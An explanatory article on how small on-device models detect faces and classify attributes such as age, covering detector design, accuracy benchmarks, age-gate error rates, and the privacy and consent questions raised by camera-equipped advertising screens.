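# Real-time face detection and face attribute classification: privacy, bias and consent when the analysis runs on cheap local devices

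## Finding, classifying and recognising faces: the basic terms

Face detection automatically determines whether and where human faces appear in a photograph or video frame, but not whose they are. Attribute classification assigns a label, such as an age, a sex or an expression, to a detected face. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces, either to confirm an identity that someone claims or to find out who someone is. Small models can now detect and classify faces many times a second on a phone, a pair of glasses or the computer behind an advertising screen, without needing to send images elsewhere. The people in front of those cameras have often not agreed to the analysis and may not notice it. What they can object to and which laws protect them depend a good deal on which of these tasks the software performs and what it keeps afterwards.

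In ordinary usage, "facial recognition" covers several different tasks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Facial recognition* (2019), a short guide by a British research body, includes unlocking a phone, matching shoppers against a watchlist and checking a customer's age at a self-checkout among the examples people group under that name. An age check does not require knowing who the customer is. MITRE's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2021), a guide for policymakers from an American non-profit research organisation, uses "recognition" only for attempts to establish identity and treats estimating age, gender or ethnicity as a different technology with a different history.

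### From a frame to a face

A shop might have an advertising screen beside its door, with a small camera on top. A woman walks past and glances at the advert. The camera produces a stream of still pictures, called frames. At a resolution of 1,280 by 720, each frame is a grid of about 920,000 coloured dots. The software has not yet picked out a person in the frame, though anyone who knows the woman could recognise her immediately.

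The detector takes in the frame and returns a short record for each face. Google's *Face Detector*, the developers' guide to a freely available detector for phones and web pages, describes a typical record. It contains a box (a rectangle around the face), six landmarks marking the eyes, the tip of the nose, the mouth and a point beside each ear, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the guide's sample output for a picture of two people, one box begins 126 pixels from the left edge and 100 from the top, is 463 pixels wide and high, and has a score of 0.9729. The other face has a score of 0.9251. The seventeen numbers for each face (four for the box, one for the score and twelve for the landmarks) indicate whether a face is present and where it is.

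Developers can choose a detector's range. MediaPipe's *Face Detection*, documentation for the same Google toolkit, recommends one model for faces within two metres of the camera and another for faces within five. At the shop door, that choice could determine whether the screen detects only people who stop in front of it or also people passing on the pavement behind them.

### Thresholds, false positives and misses

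A face detector draws boxes around possible faces and gives each box a confidence score. The software discards any box that scores below the confidence threshold, which Google sets to 0.5 by default and a developer can change in one line of code. A false positive is a box that passes the threshold but contains no face. A miss is a real face for which no box passes the threshold, and the miss rate is the share of real faces that the detector misses.

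Suppose that ten people are in view of the shop's camera. The detector puts a box on each of their faces, with scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.22; the two lowest belong to a man in a hood and a girl who has half turned away. It also puts a box on a wall clock (0.63) and one on a patterned handbag (0.34). The results then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Faces found | Faces missed | False positives | People the screen counts |
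|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

No threshold in the table eliminates both missed faces and false detections. A newsroom that blurs faces before publishing a video would choose a low threshold and accept that the detector may also blur a clock, because a missed face exposes someone. An advertiser who pays per viewer might prefer a high threshold to avoid paying for false detections. At 0.5, the screen's count of nine people is nearly right only because its three mistakes partly cancel out. We also can't tell from a miss rate of 20% whether the people the detector missed have anything in common.

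### A label or a faceprint

Once the detector has found the woman's face, the software usually cuts it out of the frame (the crop), then uses landmarks to turn and scale it so that the eyes sit in a standard position (the alignment). Paravision, which develops face recognition systems, explains in its *Introduction to Face Recognition* that its matching does not rely on measuring distances between landmarks, although people sometimes suppose it does. The output of this step is a small, upright picture of her face, which a separate model then analyses to answer questions about her.

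Software that estimates ages and software that identifies people can be identical up to this point, but they differ in what they do with the cropped face. *The Elements of End-to-end Deep Face Recognition* (2020), a survey of the technical literature, lists three elements of a recognition system: detection, alignment and representation, which converts the face into numbers for comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes detection as the usual first step for both classification and matching.

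In attribute classification, a model takes the crop and returns a label from a list that its developers fixed in advance, or a number such as an age in years. For the woman at the door, the output might be "female, 35 to 44". This label is the model's estimate of which category her face most resembles, and it can be wrong without any sign of the error on the screen. Thousands of other women would receive the same label. The shop can add the label to a tally of the day's audience or use it to choose the next advert.

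A recognition model instead returns a faceprint, also called an embedding or a template, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the model to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. A faceprint alone doesn't show who someone is, but it becomes informative when software compares it with a gallery, a collection of previously stored faceprints.

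Verification compares one face with one stored record to check whether a person is who she claims to be. If the woman pays by face at the till, she claims an account and the software checks her against the faceprint on file for it. Identification searches many records to find out who a person is, if she is in the gallery at all. A camera at the door that compares everyone with a list of loyalty-card holders, or of suspected shoplifters, performs identification. It has to compute a faceprint for every person who walks in, including the great majority who are on no list. The EU's AI Act makes much the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines verification as one-to-one, and identification as comparing a person's biometric data with the data of individuals in a database.

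A gallery need not contain names. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists two kinds of matching that can work without them: clustering, which sorts pictures into one group per person, and tracking, which follows one person from camera to camera. The shop could store faceprints under serial numbers and learn that the same unnamed woman has come by four times this week. This counts as recognition even if nobody finds out who she is, because the software compares her face with stored ones.

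Matching software computes a similarity score for two faceprints and declares a match if the score reaches a set threshold. A false match pairs pictures of two different people, and a false non-match is a failure to pair two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more false non-matches, according to the American developer ROC's *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018). The match threshold is separate from the detector's threshold, which determines whether part of an image counts as a face, so a system can be strict about one and lax about the other.

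European law treats labels and faceprints differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered two versions of the shop in its guidelines on video surveillance. In the first, the owner tailors adverts to customers' age and gender with software that classifies them without creating a template to single anyone out. That processing falls outside Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which contains the EU's strictest rules on sensitive data, although the rest of the regulation may still apply. In the second, the owner tailors adverts by face recognition and needs the explicit consent of everyone the camera captures, even if the software deletes each template as fast as it can.

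Definitions of "recognition" differ. EFF applies the word to any collection and processing of faceprints, including what it calls face analysis, which is guessing demographics or mood from a faceprint without comparing it to anyone else's. By that definition, a screen that estimates age from a faceprint is a recognition system even though it never matches two faces. The disagreement is partly about words, but there is also a factual question of whether a given classifier, while computing its label, produces numbers that could also be used for matching. MITRE's narrower definition, which requires comparison, has the advantage of leaving that question open for investigation.

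### Who is involved, and where the model runs

The woman at the door is the subject, the person whose face the software analyses. She is also a bystander, because she neither owns the device nor chose to use it. Someone who unlocks their own phone with their face is a subject but not a bystander. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the camera and uses its output, in this case the shop or an advertising company that rents the spot. A device maker builds the screen and its camera, and a software supplier provides the detector and the classifier.

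The operator of a camera and the supplier of its detection software are often separate firms. Late in 2025, commuters in Toronto noticed cameras on advertising screens near Union Station, the city's main railway hub. Berkovich (2025) reported in *Canada Opens Privacy Probe Into DooH Screens Near Toronto’s Union Station* that the operator was Cineplex Digital Media, which the American company Creative Realities had just acquired, and that the detection software came from Quividi, a supplier in Paris. Such an operator may know only what the supplier has told it about the software, while the supplier does not choose where the camera points. The AI Act uses different terms for these roles. In the text published by the European Commission, a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, and a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. "Operator" covers both,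 as well as manufacturers, importers and distributors.

With on-device processing, the model runs on the hardware that holds the camera or on a device paired with it. Otherwise, the camera sends its pictures over a network to a server, which runs the model. Detection can run without a server. Google measured an average of about three milliseconds per image for its short-range model on a Pixel 6 phone. A device that analyses images locally may still send out the results. According to Quividi's *Privacy is the architecture*, the company's software analyses video on the computer that drives the screen and sends a stream of records to the cloud, including head counts, attention times and estimates of age and gender. Designers can also split the work between the device and a server. A camera might find and crop faces locally, then send the crops, or only the faceprints, to a server that holds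 the gallery. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "it runs on the device" unless they also know which steps run there and what the device transmits.

### The defence that operators give

When members of the public object to such systems, operators and suppliers tend to answer in the same terms. The University of Waterloo gave a compact version when students complained about snack vending machines with cameras, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) lists its three claims:

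1. The software performs face detection and not face recognition, so it does not identify or track anyone.
2. It processes facial images in real time, and never permanently records them or transmits them elsewhere.
3. Its output is anonymous data that nobody can link to a specific individual.

The advertising industry makes the same case. Quividi states that its software discards each frame from working memory after 60 to 200 milliseconds, that it creates no biometric templates, and that its statistics cannot be traced to a person. The company also cites an audit by a German privacy certifier. Advertima, another supplier, likewise contrasts facial detection with facial recognition in *5 ways to Protect Customer Data Privacy of In-Store Shoppers* and calls its demographic data anonymous. According to CP24's *What to know about the ads that could be recording you* (2025), a notice on the Toronto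 screens read "no images and no data unique to an individual person is recorded".

The claims concern different steps, so one can be true while another is false. A system might store no pictures but still compute a faceprint of everyone who passes, or it might only detect faces but save every frame to disk. A record without a name might still identify a person if someone can combine it with other records, such as a card payment made at the same moment.

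The contrast between detection and recognition also leaves out classification, the task between them. A screen that estimates age and gender does more than detect faces, and Quividi describes software that extracts features from faces to sort people into broad demographic groups. A passer-by cannot tell from the industry's label, "anonymous video analytics", which tasks a screen is running. Cineplex Digital Media's *Anonymous Video Analytics*, the operator's public explanation of its mall and concourse kiosks, describes counting "body-like shapes" and transmitting a tally and an average dwell time (how long a shape stays in view of the camera). It does not mention age or gender, while the notice near Union Station mentioned both. The two texts may describe different installations, since Quividi offers face detection as an option and can count bodies without it, but the two kinds of screen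 could look the same from the pavement. Global News' *Canada’s privacy commissioner probing facial detection ads near Union Station* (2025) reports that the commissioner opened an investigation in December 2025, in response to public complaints, into whether the Toronto screens comply with the federal privacy law for businesses.

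## How small models find faces in real time

A detector keeps up with live video if it finishes one frame before the next arrives, which gives it 40 milliseconds at 25 frames a second. A face can appear anywhere in the frame and at almost any size, so a program that checks every possible square has to check hundreds of thousands of them. Engineers first reduced this work by abandoning unpromising squares early. More recent detectors run one small neural network over a shrunken copy of the whole frame.

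### Rejecting most of the picture early

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) described a face detector about 15 times as fast as the fastest earlier one. It slides a 24-by-24-pixel window across a grey-scale image, then repeats the sweep with larger windows. The 130 test photographs contained about 75 million windows, nearly 580,000 per photograph, but only 507 faces. Because almost every window has no face in it, the detector is designed to spend as little computation as possible on those windows.

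The detector uses rectangle features to compare the brightness of neighbouring areas. Each feature is the sum of the pixel values in one rectangle minus the sum in the rectangle beside it (some features use three or four rectangles). One window has more than 180,000 possible features, so a training algorithm called AdaBoost selects the useful ones. In each round it chooses the feature that best separates faces from other pictures, then gives more weight to the pictures that feature misclassified. The first feature it chose compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

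To avoid the slow work of adding up the pixels in every rectangle, the program builds an integral image, a grid in which each entry holds the sum of all the pixel values above and to the left of that point. To find the sum inside any rectangle, it adds the entries at the bottom-right and top-left corners, then subtracts those at the top right and bottom left. If those entries are 1,300, 200, 500 and 650, the sum is 1,300 + 200 − 500 − 650 = 350. A large rectangle takes no longer to sum than a small one, so the program can enlarge the window instead of making a series of shrunken copies of the picture. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, put the time for making twelve such copies at about 0.05 seconds, nearly as long as their entire search.

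Using features that were fast to compute did not by itself make a detector accurate or fast enough. A classifier with 200 of them found 95% of faces and wrongly accepted one window in 14,084, which would produce about 5,300 false faces in 75 million windows. It also took 0.7 seconds per picture. The cascade replaces this single test with 38 shorter ones, starting with the easiest, and drops a window as soon as it fails one. Viola and Jones tuned a two-feature test so that it accepted every face in a validation set and rejected 60% of the other windows, using about 60 processor instructions.

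The pass rates multiply along the chain. If each of ten tests keeps 99% of faces and 30% of other windows, together they keep about 90% of the faces (0.99¹⁰) and about six in a million of the other windows (0.3¹⁰). The full cascade contained 6,061 features, but the program evaluated an average of only ten per window.

The Viola-Jones detector processed 15 frames a second, each 384 by 288 pixels, on a 700 MHz desktop processor, and two frames a second on a Compaq handheld. At a threshold that produced 10 false detections across the whole test, it found 76.1% of the faces. A looser threshold raised that to 93.9% but produced 167 false detections. Viola and Jones trained the detector only on upright, frontal faces and tested it only on frontal ones.

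### BlazeFace: one pass over a small picture

Newer detectors learn their own features. A convolutional neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called kernels, across its input. At every position, it multiplies the input values by the kernel's numbers and adds up the products. Training sets the kernels' numbers, called weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters. A layer's output is a stack of grids called channels. One channel might respond to edges, and a channel in a later layer might respond to something like an eye.

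*BlazeFace* (Bazarevsky, Kartynnik and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network, designed at Google for phone cameras. The front-camera version works on a copy of the frame that is only 128 by 128 pixels. The arithmetic in a layer grows with the number of positions where its kernels are applied, so halving the width and height of the input cuts the arithmetic to a quarter.

The network also splits most of its convolutions into two steps. In a standard convolution, every output channel has a separate kernel for every input channel. A depthwise-separable convolution first applies one kernel to each input channel on its own (the depthwise step), then mixes the channels at each position (the pointwise step). The cost depends on the width of the grid (*s*), the width of the kernel (*k*) and the numbers of input and output channels (*c* and *d*). One of BlazeFace's middle layers has a grid of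 32 by 32, kernels of 5 by 5, and 48 channels going in and coming out:

| Operation | Multiply-adds | In this layer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolution | *s*² × *k*² × *c* × *d* | 58,982,400 | 57,600 |
| Depthwise step | *s*² × *k*² × *c* | 1,228,800 | 1,200 |
| Pointwise step | *s*² × *c* × *d* | 2,359,296 | 2,304 |
| Depthwise and pointwise together | | 3,588,096 | 3,504 |

The split version needs about one-sixteenth of the arithmetic and of the weights. The layers that Bazarevsky and colleagues list, excluding the small output layers, add up to about 56,000 weights and 33 million multiply-adds per frame. A single standard convolution of the shape in the table would have more weights than all those layers combined.

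Most of the remaining arithmetic is in the pointwise step, so enlarging the kernel from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 adds only 28% to this layer's total. Each layer then covers a wider patch of the picture, and the network needs fewer layers to cover a face.

The chain ends in a coarse grid of 8 by 8 cells, each with six anchors, which are default squares at fixed places in the picture. For each of these 384 anchors, the network outputs a confidence score and the adjustments that would turn the square into a tight box around a face. Similar detectors went on to grids of 4 by 4 and smaller, but BlazeFace stops at 8 by 8 and places more anchors there because starting each layer on a phone's graphics processor takes a fixed amount of time. In one experiment with another network, this overhead took up about one millisecond of a 4.9-millisecond run.

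Several anchors usually produce boxes for the same face, and the software has to reduce them to one. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it. In video, this makes the box jump. Suppose one box has its left edge at pixel 50 and a score of 0.9, and another has its left edge at pixel 54 and a score of 0.6. If the scores swap in the next frame, the edge moves four pixels although the face hasn't moved. BlazeFace instead averages the boxes, weighted by score, which puts the edge at 51.6 in the first frame and 52.4 in the second. Viola and Jones had already averaged overlapping boxes, without weights. In Google's tests, weighted averaging reduced jitter by 40% on front-camera pictures and raised accuracy by 10%.

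On an iPhone XS, BlazeFace took 0.6 milliseconds per frame, against 2.1 for a detector built on MobileNetV2, a general-purpose network for phones. Its average precision was also higher, at 98.6% against 98.0%. Average precision, the usual measure of a detector's accuracy, is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more of the faces. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together. BlazeFace placed its boxes less exactly than the larger network, with a typical error of 10.4% of the distance between the eyes, against 7.4%.

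Google measured this high score on 2,000 of its own pictures and, for the front camera, counted only faces that filled more than a fifth of the image. In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, such a face is at least 57 pixels across.

### Small and distant faces

*WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced a much harder test, which is still a standard one. It contains 32,203 pictures of 60 kinds of event, with 393,703 labelled faces. Half of the faces are between 10 and 50 pixels high, compared with 8% in an older test, FDDB. The easy, medium and hard levels are based on how many of the faces a general-purpose object detector found, which was 92%, 76% and 34% respectively. Yang and colleagues also ran four existing face detectors, including Viola and Jones's, and none scored above 12% on small, unobstructed faces.

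Most developers shrink pictures before detection, which makes the faces even smaller. *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) reports face sizes in the hard set, which also includes the easier faces, when the longer side of each picture is 640 pixels. At that size, 79% of the faces are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, 52% are smaller than 16 by 16, and 13% are smaller than 8 by 8.

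Larger input images improve accuracy but require more computation. TinaFace, a large detector that Guo and colleagues examined, scored 81.4% on the hard set at 640 pixels and 93.0% at 1,650. The number of multiply-adds per image rose from 173 billion to 1,022 billion.

Guo and colleagues looked for cheaper ways to find small faces. Their detector, SCRFD, differs from earlier ones in two respects:

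- **Training examples.** They let the training crops extend past the edge of the photograph, so that faces came out smaller after resizing. The number of anchors that matched a face at the 16-pixel scale rose from 72,300 to 118,300 in each round of training.
- **Where the arithmetic goes.** They trained 320 randomly configured networks with the same total cost and checked where the best ones spent it. In the main part of the network, the best designs spent about 80% in the early layers, where the grid is still fine enough to show a small face.

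With a budget of 2.5 billion multiply-adds, the first change raised the hard score from 67.3% to 74.5%, and both changes together raised it to 77.9%.

A small model loses the most accuracy on the faces that are hardest to see. SCRFD's smallest version does about one sixty-seventh of the arithmetic of its largest. It scores 90.6% on the easy set, compared with 96.1% for the largest version, and 68.5% on the hard set, compared with 85.3%.

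A face 60 pixels wide in the shop-door camera's 1,280-pixel-wide frame is 30 pixels wide after the frame is shrunk to 640 pixels, and 6 pixels wide after it is shrunk to 128. A detector built for selfies has little chance of finding a face that small. The models that need the least computation therefore mainly detect people close to the camera, and an operator who wants to detect faces on the far pavement has to use more computation or a longer lens.

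### Fewer weights and fewer bits

Counting multiply-adds does not reliably predict speed, because processors also spend time moving data. *EResFD* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2022) timed both kinds of convolution on an ordinary processor. With 16 channels or fewer, the standard kind was faster, although it does nearly six times as much arithmetic at 16. The researchers reasoned that a network looking for only one kind of object could manage with few channels, and built a detector with 16 throughout. The detector, also called EResFD, has about 92,000 parameters and analyses a 640 by 480 picture in 37.7 milliseconds on a server processor.

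EResFD's score of 80.4% on the hard set is not comparable with the small SCRFD model's lower score. To measure accuracy, Jeong and colleagues ran the detector on several sizes of each picture and on mirror images, then merged the results. Their time of 37.7 milliseconds covers only a single pass. The test method greatly affects the score. A light version of RetinaFace scores 81.0% on the hard set in Jeong and colleagues' comparison but 47.3% in that of Guo and colleagues, who ran each picture once at 640 pixels. A camera working in real time is much closer to the second test.

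Pruning removes parts of a trained network that contribute little. *B-FPGM* (Kaparinos and Mezaris, 2025) prunes EResFD by removing whole filters, the sets of kernels that each produce one output channel. Within a layer, the method finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters, and treats the filters nearest to it as redundant. It first sets these filters to zero and continues training, so that any that prove useful can recover. It then removes the redundant filters permanently and trains the network briefly once more.

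Some layers tolerate this better than others. Kaparinos and Mezaris divided the network into six groups of layers and used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, to set a pruning rate for each. In the version with half the parameters, the search left the first two groups intact and removed 70% of two later ones. The table compares the results with those of an earlier method that prunes every layer equally:

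| Version of EResFD | Parameters | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned, retrained | 92,208 | 86.6% | 77.3% |
| B-FPGM, about 20% removed | 71,673 | 86.0% | 74.8% |
| B-FPGM, about half removed | 45,578 | 79.6% | 69.9% |
| Equal pruning, about half removed | 47,284 | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| B-FPGM, about 60% removed | 37,030 | 69.7% | 60.5% |

Removing a fifth of the parameters lowers the score on easy faces by almost nothing. Removing half lowers scores by about seven points on both the easy and hard sets, and beyond that they drop quickly. Equal pruning lowers scores much more on the hard set than on the easy one, so the way a developer compresses a detector affects how well it finds distant faces, even at the same file size.

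Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. Developers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. An 8-bit number takes one byte but has only 256 possible values, which the software spaces evenly over the range of the weights. If the weights in a layer range from −1.27 to 1.27, a step of 0.01 covers them. The software then stores a weight of 0.437 as the whole number 44, which represents 0.44. This rounding changes each weight by at most 0.005. Many chips also process 8-bit whole numbers faster than 32-bit numbers and with less energy.

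The detector in Google's MediaPipe toolkit has about 135,000 parameters in a file of about 260 kilobytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. At 8 bits per parameter, its weights would take about 135 kilobytes, compared with 92 kilobytes for EResFD and 46 for the half-size version of EResFD.

The rounding often does little harm. Baobaid and Meribout (2025), in *Leveraging Simultaneous Usage of Edge GPU Hardware Engines for Video Face Detection*, cite a test in which 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a small recognition network both scored between 98.6% and 98.7%. A few components of their own detector could not run in 8-bit form on one of the chip's accelerators and fell back to 16 bits, which slowed data transfer.

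### Speed and power on current hardware

*A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) sorts the hardware for local image analysis into three tiers. The top tier consists of small computers that draw 5 to 25 watts and have a graphics processor or a separate AI accelerator. A Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer about the size of a bank card, belongs in this tier when it has an add-on accelerator rated at 26 trillion operations a second. The middle tier consists of processors with a small neural accelerator on the same chip, which can run on milliwatts. The lowest tier consists of microcontrollers, the simple chips inside appliances and sensors, which also run on milliwatts and have less than a megabyte of working memory.

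At 30 frames a second, BlazeFace's 33 million multiply-adds per frame come to about two billion operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately. That is less than a thousandth of the add-on's rated capacity. No program reaches the rated figure, because chips are idle while data loads, but the margin is so wide that arithmetic hardly limits a small detector on such a board. Software can affect speed more. In *Face Detection on Mobile*, Khabarlak (2022) ran the 256-pixel version of BlazeFace on the main processor of an Android phone with a 2018 flagship chip and measured 83 milliseconds per frame, compared with 71 for Viola and Jones's method. Google reported a few milliseconds on phones of that period, using the front-camera version on the graphics processor.

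On a microcontroller, memory is the tighter constraint. Two of BlazeFace's early layers each take in a 64 by 64 grid with 24 channels and produce another of the same size. Holding both grids at once requires about 197 kilobytes at 8 bits per value and 786 kilobytes at 32 bits, several times the size of the weights. Whether the model fits can therefore depend on quantisation. Some specialised chips use very little power. Baobaid and Meribout cite a recognition chip that processes 240 pictures a second on 2.78 milliwatts, although each picture measures 120 by 120 pixels and may contain only one face.

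Baobaid and Meribout took their own measurements at the upper end of the range, running a detector and a recognition network together on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful embedded computer. The video was 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with up to nine faces in view. The system processed 192 frames a second while its graphics processor drew 4.6 watts. Each frame took about 75 milliseconds to pass through, but the stages worked on different frames at the same time. Moving detection to a separate accelerator cut the graphics processor's power use by about 0.3 watts but raised the main processor's by about 0.5 watts, so the total rose slightly. Adding a second video stream barely changed the power use, so one such computer can serve more than one camera.

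### One search per frame, further work per face

BlazeFace and SCRFD perform the same calculations on an empty street as on a crowd, because the network covers the whole picture. Detection time depends on the size of the picture the model receives, which may be much smaller than the one the camera takes. The early layers require the most arithmetic because their grids are the largest. In BlazeFace, the first three layers account for about half of the total.

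Everything after detection, from cropping to age estimation or recognition, happens once per face. As a rough formula:

time per frame = detection time + number of faces × time per face

Baobaid and Meribout timed seven frames on the graphics processor. Detection took about 9 milliseconds on average and recognition about 20. Their videos showed around four faces at a time, which suggests that recognition takes about 5 milliseconds per face. At those rates, a frame with one face would take 14 milliseconds and a frame with twenty would take 109, with detection taking 9 milliseconds in both cases.

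The rule does not hold for every detector. Khabarlak found that Viola and Jones's cascade slowed down as faces appeared, which is expected because it saves time by rejecting windows without faces. Unexpectedly, the 256-pixel BlazeFace was slowest when no face was in view, and the 128-pixel version showed no clear trend.

A face usually stays near the same place from one frame to the next, so developers can avoid much of the repeated work. Bazarevsky and colleagues describe a system that uses the model tracing a face's outline to supply the box for the next frame, and runs the detector again only when it loses the face. Baobaid and Meribout (2025), in *Edge-GPU Based Face Tracking for Face Detection and Recognition Acceleration*, applied the same idea to recognition. Their software gives each newly detected face an ID number, follows it from frame to frame and runs the recognition model only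 when a new number appears. Together with better use of the chip's accelerators, this raised the speed to 290 frames a second with an average of six faces per frame, and saved about 0.8 watts. The saving depends on the software keeping track of which face is which while people remain in view.

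## What a classifier can read from a face

An attribute is any property that a developer records as a label for a face, such as age, gender or expression. Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels on a set of example pictures as closely as possible. Those labels alone define "angry" or "35 to 44" for the classifier, so its output can only be evidence of whatever they recorded.

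| What the label records | Example | Where the label comes from | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checkable fact | Date of birth | A passport or visa file | The estimate differs from the document |
| A self-description | Gender | The subject's own statement | The output contradicts the subject |
| An annotator's impression | Expression | Someone paid to look at the picture | The output differs from what an onlooker would have picked |
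| A trait the face may not show | Sexual orientation, politics | A dating profile or questionnaire | The output differs from the subject's answer |

An attribute's name does not always show how it was labeled. Some age datasets contain birth dates and others contain strangers' guesses, and a model trained on guesses learns to predict how old people look. Gender labels are often annotators' impressions too, which matters when researchers audit gender classifiers for bias.

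### One crop, several labels

A camera can report age, sex and expression using a single network. Developers commonly train one whose early layers turn the cropped face into a list of numbers called features, then attach a small output layer, or head, for each attribute. Training minimizes the heads' combined error, so the shared layers learn features that are useful to each head. With 256 features, a head for six expressions needs only 1,536 weights (256 × 6), plus a few constants, so adding it to a system that already reports another attribute takes very little extra computation.

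A head that chooses between categories first produces a raw score for each one. The usual way to convert the scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*)

Suppose the scores are 2 for happy, 1 for neutral, 0 for surprised, and −1 each for angry, sad and afraid. The probabilities are then about 0.61 for happy, 0.22 for neutral, 0.08 for surprised and 0.03 for each of the other three. The formula always makes the six probabilities add up to 1, and one label will still come first if the woman at the shop door is squinting into the sun.

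If a model is well calibrated, about 61% of the faces that it scores 0.61 for "happy" have the label "happy" in data like the test set. The score does not mean that the person is 61% happy. Calibration can fail when the camera, the lighting or the mix of people changes. Because the labels record annotators' impressions, even a perfectly calibrated model can predict feelings poorly.

Age estimators often output a single number. Others give a probability for each year of age and report the average, which can hide uncertainty. For example, a 40% chance of 17 and a 60% chance of 25 average to 21.8.

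### How accurately software estimates age

Of all the attributes, age has the best evidence, because a birth date gives the correct answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main test, in which it tries developers' software on photographs they never see. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results, and its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms and about eleven million photographs from government files.

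The main measure of accuracy in age estimation is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and true age. Errors of +2, −3 and +4 years give a mean absolute error of 3. According to NIST, the best algorithm in 2014 had an error of 4.3 years on a set of visa photographs and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. By 2024, the best error on the same photographs was 3.1 years, an improvement of 1.2 years over a decade in which image recognition advanced greatly.

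For people aged 18 to 24, the group that matters most at an age check, the August 2025 results varied widely with the algorithm and the photographs:

| Photographs | Number, all ages | Lowest error, ages 18–24 | Highest error, ages 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications in Mexico | 6.2 million | 2.6 years | 10.5 years |
| Webcam pictures at US borders | 2.7 million | 2.4 years | 5.7 years |
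| US police mugshots | 1.5 million | 1.9 years | 7.5 years |
| US immigration office portraits | 1.1 million | 2.2 years | 5.9 years |

The algorithm with the 10.5-year error on visa photographs had an error of 2.8 years on mugshots. A buyer who saw only the mugshot result would not have known about the larger error on visa photographs.

Even the hardest of these pictures are easier to classify than those from a camera watching passers-by. At the border, an officer points the webcam at a cooperating traveller, and the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart. A face 60 pixels wide, like the one at the shop door, has eyes less than 30 pixels apart and may be turned away from the camera.

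The software in the test is also much larger than the detectors described earlier. The smallest submission takes up about 164 megabytes, including its program libraries. Processing takes between 27 milliseconds and 1.2 seconds per picture, and only two of the 33 submissions could analyse a face in every frame at 25 frames a second. Both came from the German company Dermalog, and neither was among the most accurate. A device maker can estimate age once per person instead of once per frame, or use a smaller model, but NIST's best figures do not show how accurate a smaller model would be.

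Results have kept improving since then. In February 2026, an algorithm from ROC reached an average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women, the lowest of any submission for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. In May, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that average errors and the gaps between groups were both falling among the newest algorithms. Still, no single algorithm is best. Singal's *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026) notes that the rankings change with the weight given to each age, the subjects' demographics, the image resolution and the threshold.

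### Why one person's estimate moves around

The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, holding the camera the same way each time. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on 1,991 of these pictures, and their age estimates jumped by years from one day to the next. Nearly every estimate from the original six algorithms was too high, typically by about five years. Across all 33 algorithms, the average error on his photos ranged from 3.0 to 10.8 years.

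The estimates also varied within a 60-second phone video of one of the researchers, even while he sat almost still. They varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

Averaging estimates over several seconds of video smooths out the frame-to-frame jumps, but it doesn't correct a consistent error, such as always estimating a man to be five years older than he is. The jumps also matter at an age check that allows repeated attempts, since a 17-year-old who fails once can change his expression, put on glasses and try again. The evaluation excludes such interactive sessions, so its error rates apply only to single pictures.

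### An age gate with and without a margin

The simplest rule for a website restricted to people aged 18 or over is to admit anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. Many services instead use a challenge age, under a rule known as Challenge-25. They admit anyone who appears to be at least 25 and ask everybody else for further proof, such as an identity document.

The following table is a hypothetical illustration. It assumes a mean absolute error of 2.5 years, with errors that follow a bell curve and are too high as often as too low. For a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, or 3.1 years here. Each row represents 1,000 people halfway between two birthdays.

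| Age | Mistake | Threshold of 18 | Threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Wrongly passed | 132 | fewer than 1 |
| 16 | Wrongly passed | 316 | 3 |
| 17 | Wrongly passed | 437 | 8 |
| 18 | Wrongly stopped | 437 | 981 |
| 20 | Wrongly stopped | 212 | 925 |
| 22 | Wrongly stopped | 75 | 788 |
| 25 | Wrongly stopped | 8 | 437 |
| 30 | Wrongly stopped | 0 | 40 |

For anyone near 18, the accuracy of a face-based age check is close to chance. Adding a safety margin above 18 means that very few minors get through, but the check then also stops nearly all adults under 21. Those adults must provide the identity document that the face scan was meant to make unnecessary.

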